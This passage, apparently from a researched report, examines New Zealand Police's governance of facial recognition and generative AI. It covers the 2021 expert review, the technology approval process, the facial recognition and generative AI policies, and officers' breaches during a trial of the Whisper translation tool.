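Māori would probably bear more of the harm even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. They made up about 16% of the population but 38% of the people police took action against. If they also made up 38% of a police database and false matches were random, a Māori person would be about three times as likely as anyone else to be falsely matched. A better algorithm would reduce errors but not change that ratio. The 38% database share is an assumption, because Lynch and Chen could find no ethnic breakdown of the images.

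Chen told Policing Insight, a trade publication, that people put too much of the blame for FRT's problems on bias. Lynch and Chen supported this view in the 2021 review, writing that if developers fix the bias, the harm may shift towards over-surveillance because police can do more with a system that works. They pointed to number-plate recognition, which is often more than 99% accurate, as an example of how police might use facial recognition once it becomes reliable.

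This is a good argument against treating accuracy as the only test. People who oppose FRT solely for its mistakes will have little left to argue when the mistakes become rare. But even if the main harm shifts from bias to over-surveillance, it could still fall unfairly, since police could point an accurate system mostly at Māori neighbourhoods. In the review, Lynch and Chen also called bias a "critical consideration" for live use.

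### The police response, and whether a promise is enough

New Zealand Police accepted all ten recommendations in their 2021 release, *Police release findings from independent expert review of Facial Recognition Technology*. They promised not to deploy live facial recognition and to consult the public before changing that position. Trained specialists would continue to use retrospective facial recognition.

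Police promised less than Lynch and Chen had recommended. They set no minimum period, and their statement did not adopt the seven conditions as a list. They said they would wait until they "fully understood" the security, privacy, legal and ethical impact, which is a weaker test because police could understand the harm and still go ahead. They also agreed only "in principle" to apply their own rules to other organisations' systems. Lynch and Chen had wanted police to refuse live matches offered by private owners during any pause, so that police could not get around it by using a shop's cameras.

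Amnesty International welcomed the review, but in *People have a right to privacy and freedom of assembly*, its campaigns director, Lisa Woods, also called for "effective and robust regulation". Amnesty argued that FRT can enable mass surveillance and discriminatory policing even when it works, which is similar to Chen's point about accuracy.

The case for police restraining themselves is mostly practical. They could announce a pause immediately, while a new law would have taken much longer. A policy is also easier to revise as the technology changes, and the pause gave the public a commitment to hold police to.

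But police could also lift it without asking Parliament. The Clearview trial had shown that internal approval could mean little, because a governance group supported the test and the Commissioner still didn't know about it. In November 2020, Lynch told RNZ that there was "probably very little" to stop police from introducing live FRT. People whose faces were scanned would also have had few ways to challenge the police. They can complain to the Privacy Commissioner and then to a tribunal, but they cannot enforce most of the Privacy Act's principles in court. New Zealand's internal reviewers had cited South Wales Police as an example of safe and responsible use, but a man scanned by that force took it to court in Britain, and judges eventually found its use of live FRT unlawful.

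A law would let people outside the police enforce the limits, though it would not necessarily be stricter, because Parliament could authorise live FRT as easily as restrict it. Lynch and Chen described a model from Scotland, where a law created an independent Biometrics Commissioner to oversee how police collect, use and destroy data such as facial images. The pause was therefore a useful stopgap but no substitute for legislation. The ten recommendations were for police, so none asked Parliament for a new law, although Chen had argued for one a year earlier. Lynch and Chen expected law reform to follow separately.

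Chen later joined the independent Expert Panel that advises New Zealand Police on emergent technologies. New Zealand Police (2021) announced the panel in March of that year, and its members commented on his and Lynch's draft before publication. He probably joined after November 2021, since he did not list membership among his conflicts of interest in the review. The panel is external to the police, so he had presumably left it by the time he joined their staff. New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies* currently lists Lynch as a member but not Chen.

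## What does he do at New Zealand Police, and have the safeguards held?

Chen joined the police staff some time after November 2022. By July 2024 he was Chief Advisor: Technology Assurance, and that month he explained the force's facial recognition rules in a webinar. He still held the job in March 2025, when he gave a talk at Victoria University of Wellington, *Acceptable Use of Generative AI* (Chen, 2025). In it he described his job as managing technology-related risks for staff, the police as an organisation and the public. Koi Tū's undated profile also lists the job, but neither the talk nor the profile confirms that he was still there in late 2026.

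Police created Chen's department after the Clearview trial, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition policy for New Zealand police outlines acceptable use*. The department's job was to weigh privacy, security, legal and ethical questions in a purchasing process that had focused on money. Chen called this "being a critical friend".

The role is mostly advisory. Under New Zealand Police's *Trial or adoption of new policing technology* (2024), the Chief Advisor keeps the central record of technologies on trial or in use, and staff must tell him how trials are going and when the way a technology is used changes. His team assesses proposals, but other people approve them.

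The limits on facial recognition appear to have held so far, but those on generative AI failed in at least one important case, a trial of a translation tool called Whisper.

### How a tool gets approved

Police introduced their policy on trialling or adopting technology in September 2020 and later revised it with advice from the Expert Panel on Emergent Technologies. It covers new technology, new uses of old technology, and functions that a supplier adds through an update. A tool is exempt as non-core only if it will not affect police dealings with the public, even indirectly, and will not gather new data about the public. The panel had complained that an early draft was unclear about uses the public never sees. Under the 2024 version, staff should assume the policy applies if they have any doubt.

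Approval takes five steps:

1. The person proposing the tool and the Technology Assurance team decide whether the policy applies.
2. The proposer writes a short proposal.
3. The team checks that the proposal is ready and whether it needs outside expertise, such as a Māori perspective.
4. The team assesses the risks with an internal working group. Privacy and security specialists add their own assessments if necessary.
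5. The Security and Privacy Reference Group, an internal committee, decides whether to approve the tool. A senior executive then decides whether to endorse that approval.

The assessment uses ten principles: necessity, effectiveness, lawfulness, partnership, fairness, privacy, security, proportionality, oversight and accountability, and transparency. Necessity, for example, means police can demonstrate a need for the tool. Partnership means they have considered Māori, Pacific and other communities' views and consulted the people affected. Oversight and accountability requires audit and reporting controls that ensure staff use the tool only as intended.

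Approval for a trial does not extend to permanent use. The proposer has to apply again with the results.

A recent example is SAM ANPR, software that lets officers read number plates with their work phones and alerts them to vehicles or people of interest. Police first asked the Expert Panel about wider mobile use of number-plate recognition before there was a formal proposal. In January 2026 they finished testing the app alongside the systems built into patrol cars, then approved an operational pilot. Police published the approval paper and the privacy assessment, and in November 2026 added the panel's advice on the trial.

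The privacy design is fairly strong. Each new alert overwrites the last, and nobody can search for or recover the old one. That still leaves the question of how widely police should use the tool. Only four police vehicles had built-in plate readers in September 2026, and the app could give ordinary frontline officers the same function. Police say it will find vehicles and people "that would otherwise go undetected". By the 2021 review's test, that sounds more like a new capability than a faster way of doing old work.

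The Expert Panel probably sees only a minority of proposals. According to New Zealand Police's *emergent technology* questions and answers, referral is optional and the panel typically meets about four times a year. Under the policy, most decisions are expected within four weeks. By November 2026 police had published 14 pieces of panel advice. Most were about policies, reports or broad types of technology. The exceptions were about a social media analysis tool called Zavy, a pair of geographic profiling algorithms, and mobile plate recognition. Police can withhold advice for commercial reasons, so the panel may have given more than they have published.

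Two reviews have examined the system. In May 2023 a consulting firm found that the panel gave robust advice, which had improved some proposals and led police to drop some developments. It also said the panel's effectiveness was hard to judge because few of the technologies had gone all the way from development to use. Police separately reviewed 20 proposals from 2021 to 2023, using feedback from staff and other internal stakeholders to find improvements. Neither review was designed mainly to check whether officers kept to the conditions after approval, which is where the trouble with Whisper arose.

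The public learns about the results mainly from the Technology Capabilities List. Police released the first list in July 2021 and promised to update it on an ongoing basis (New Zealand Police, 2021), but the NZ Herald reported that the 2025 list was the first in two years. Police also don't discuss some tools publicly, to protect their operational value, according to *New Zealand* (2026), a survey of AI in the justice system by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The list is useful, but people outside the police can't assume it is complete.

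### Facial recognition under the 2024 policy

The 2024 policy turned the promises Police made in 2021 into written instructions. Police may use retrospective facial recognition for lawful policing purposes if the images were lawfully obtained and the staff are trained. The software must be accurate enough and free of "an unacceptable level of bias". Police may not use live facial recognition run by other organisations, such as shops, which is a firmer position than the one in their 2021 response.

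A four-person team in National Forensic Services does the searches. Amos described the process in *Our place in the face race*, an article for the New Zealand Police Association. An investigator's supervisor first approves the request. Software then compares the unknown face with photographs police hold of prisoners, returning offenders, child sex offenders and firearms licence holders, and produces a list of candidates. It does not search passport or driver licence photographs. A trained examiner compares the facial features and writes a report, a second examiner checks it, and a supervisor signs it off. Investigators can treat the result as a lead but not as evidence.

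The team had run 98 searches by 19 September, apparently in 2024, for crimes such as murder, aggravated robbery and sexual offending. Investigators usually got an answer within a day or two. Previously, an officer would circulate the picture among colleagues and wait for somebody to recognise it. Ninety-eight searches is a small number for a national police force, but the searches cover firearms licence holders, so each one also compares the suspect with people whom police do not suspect of anything.

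In his webinar, Chen said police were "not going out fishing" and that the aim was to help human investigators work more efficiently. He said two groups, forensic services and the high tech crime group, would control the technology, and that his team would check on them at least once a year. Amos described the forensic team as the only authorised group, so it is unclear how many groups were authorised in practice.

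Chen also cited recent US government tests that, he said, showed no meaningful bias between ethnicities or genders in commercial systems. He and Lynch had been less confident in 2021. A good average result for commercial software is reassuring, but it does not show how well the police's own system works on Māori and Pasifika faces.

Despite the ban on live FRT, an officer at superintendent level or above may authorise a single live use in rare and extreme circumstances, such as a national threat with an immediate risk to life. This exception is understandable, since public consultation would take far too long in an emergency, but it weakens the 2021 promise to consult the public before using live FRT.

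External oversight is the bigger gap. Biometric Update cited RNZ's point that police audit themselves. The policy requires an audit log of searches but allows "appropriate records" for basic systems that cannot produce one. The requirement for lawful images also depends on police removing unlawful ones from their own files. RNZ noted in *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* that police held thousands of unlawfully gathered images, mostly of young Māori, which the Privacy Commissioner had ordered them to delete. In *Tamiefuna v R* (2025), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted an unlawful search when they took photographs without a specific investigative purpose and uploaded them to an intelligence database.

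Police published a new edition of the policy in October 2025. As of June 2026, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government still described police facial recognition as retrospective and "not live". That suggests the main limit has held, though most of the evidence comes from the police.

### The generative AI rules

Well before police wrote rules for generative AI, they were using other kinds of AI to sort online crime reports, help control drones, and score the risk of family violence. In May 2023 police banned generative AI outright. RNZ's *Police not looking to alter their ban on use of generative AI* (2024) reported a year later that the ban was part of the general policy on information and computer use, and that police were not working to change that policy.

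They approved a replacement on 10 March 2025, after consulting the Expert Panel on a draft. Chen set out its main rules in his talk that month:

- Police evaluate each tool separately and approve it for a limited range of uses.
- Users complete online training before they get access.
- People remain accountable for how they use the output.
- Nobody may use a tool in a fully automated way.
- Nobody may use its output in any court context.
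- Police audit use every six months, and review the policy after six months.

Staff also have to label AI output, and each tool needs an owner at superintendent level or higher. The rules cover suppliers' use of generative AI so that police cannot avoid them by outsourcing the work. Police continued to block free online tools because of the risk of leaking data. Exceptional cases can go through an urgent route, which has a high threshold for authorisation.

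Chen's case for limited approvals started from the makeup of New Zealand Police, which had about 15,000 people with very different technical skills, in districts with some autonomy. Some staff were excited by the technology, while others doubted that it worked or feared automation. Ministers wanted public services to adopt it, but police mistakes could seriously harm the public. A blanket ban would prevent safe uses as well as dangerous ones, and open access would allow both.

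Under the new policy, police can limit a tool's use by task, work group, level of authorisation or risk. They might, for example, let office staff use a chatbot to shorten a public newsletter but forbid detectives from entering a witness statement into it. Chen compared this approach to the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. He acknowledged that the EU treats any law enforcement use as high-risk or above. New Zealand Police therefore seem able to rate some of their own uses as less risky than the EU would.

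The argument is sensible, but it depends on police being able to enforce the limits. Chen's first example was Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant that he described as "very hard to limit by use case". In March 2025 police were testing it with 250 people, or about 1.7% of the organisation. It was cheap and easy to use, and police aimed it mostly at office work. A one-megabyte file limit restricted what people could do with it, but that was more a technical accident than a safeguard.

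At the time of his talk, police had not approved any generative AI tool for general or operational use. By June 2026 Copilot Chat was in active use, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. After completing training, staff can use it to draft text, summarise documents they supply, or search public sources. It has no direct access to police systems, and Microsoft does not train its models on what police enter. Police were also testing the Azure OpenAI Information Assistant, which answers questions about their internal instructions. These are cautious uses, and the Azure tool has no access to information about people.

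### The Whisper trial

Investigators had a more urgent use for AI because they often needed to translate large amounts of recorded speech, which Whisper could do quickly. Police began using Whisper in 2024 and repeatedly broke the rules of a six-month test, according to *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology* (Pennington, 2026), an RNZ report based on documents released under the OIA.

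Police had vetted Whisper for translation only. Officers also used it to transcribe English recordings, and frontline investigators used it to translate conversations in te reo Māori, the Māori language, even though the test did not allow this. Police largely suspended it in March 2025 because of the misuse and restarted it that October.

It isn't clear how a trial that began in 2024 fitted with the ban on generative AI, but police most likely treated it as an authorised exception. By July 2024, the trial-or-adoption policy explicitly included generative AI tools, so staff could formally seek approval for one. But neither that policy nor Pennington's report sets out such an exception, and in May 2024 police told RNZ that changing the ban was not a focus of their work.

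Officers also used unapproved services, including Google Translate. Police leaders called these "scary" and "risky workarounds" in the documents. These services pose a different problem from misuse of Whisper, because police may lose control of private conversations as soon as an officer uploads them. Kathryn Dalziel, a barrister and privacy law expert, told RNZ it was "absolutely unacceptable" that police had taken data home and loaded it into open-source systems.

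In a March 2025 report, Detective Inspector Stuart Mills of the National Criminal Investigations Group argued that officers should keep access to Whisper despite the breaches. He called automated transcription and translation "essential" and warned that more controls would probably make the service less effective. According to Pennington, fast translation of phone and online messages sped up several investigations, including one into the killing of Shulai Wang in Auckland.

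Mills's argument is strongest when a delay might put someone in danger or let a suspect escape. It is a weaker reason to avoid controls altogether, because logging who translated what need not slow an investigator down much. Accuracy matters even if a translation never reaches court, since a bad one can send detectives after the wrong person. A news aggregator's summary of Pennington's report, *New Zealand Police restart AI trial after officers misused unapproved models*, says one of the systems was 45% inaccurate on Māori and Pacific languages and that officers still used it. The summary doesn't identify the system or explain how the errors were measured, so the figure may be unreliable.

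Police started using Whisper without detailed audit controls, although they agreed that its logs should record more. In March 2025 they adopted a generative AI policy that promised training before access and audits every six months. Controls were still missing in July 2025, when the Security and Privacy Reference Group discussed adding Whisper to Cellebrite, a tool police already used to extract data from phones. The group wrote that there were "no SOPs [standard operating procedures], audit controls, or training materials" for its use.

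According to the same document, "no assessments or reviews are being considered for these new functionalities". Pennington reported this line in connection with making reviews public, so police may not have ruled out every internal check. If they had, that would be hard to reconcile with the trial-or-adoption policy, which applies when police turn on an extra function in an existing tool.

Pennington's report on the Whisper trial does not name Chen. The policy required staff to keep the Chief Advisor informed about trials, but there is no public evidence of what anyone told him about the breaches or what he advised. Other people were responsible for deciding whether to approve or restart a tool.

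The episode supports part of his argument for limited approvals. The ban did not stop officers from using generative AI, and some turned to less secure services. According to the aggregator's summary, police restarted Whisper after finding officers using unapproved models, and the high tech crime group then used it with additional controls. But limited approval had already failed once, because officers ignored the limits on a tool police had vetted. Written restrictions needed better logs, and preferably technical barriers, to work.

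In his October 2026 reply to RNZ, Mills said police had to balance faster access to critical information against privacy and security. He said they had "developed approved solutions" but did not name them, and described their testing, assurance and approval processes as robust. That description may fit the current system better than the one officers used in 2024, but outsiders cannot check this without the names of the solutions or the audit results.

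The Technology Capabilities List did not help much either. When someone asked under the OIA which AI products were in use or on trial, New Zealand Police referred them to the October 2025 list. Pennington found that the list did not mention translation, even though police restarted Whisper that month. Police published the Expert Panel's advice on automated transcription on 10 November 2026, three weeks after his report.
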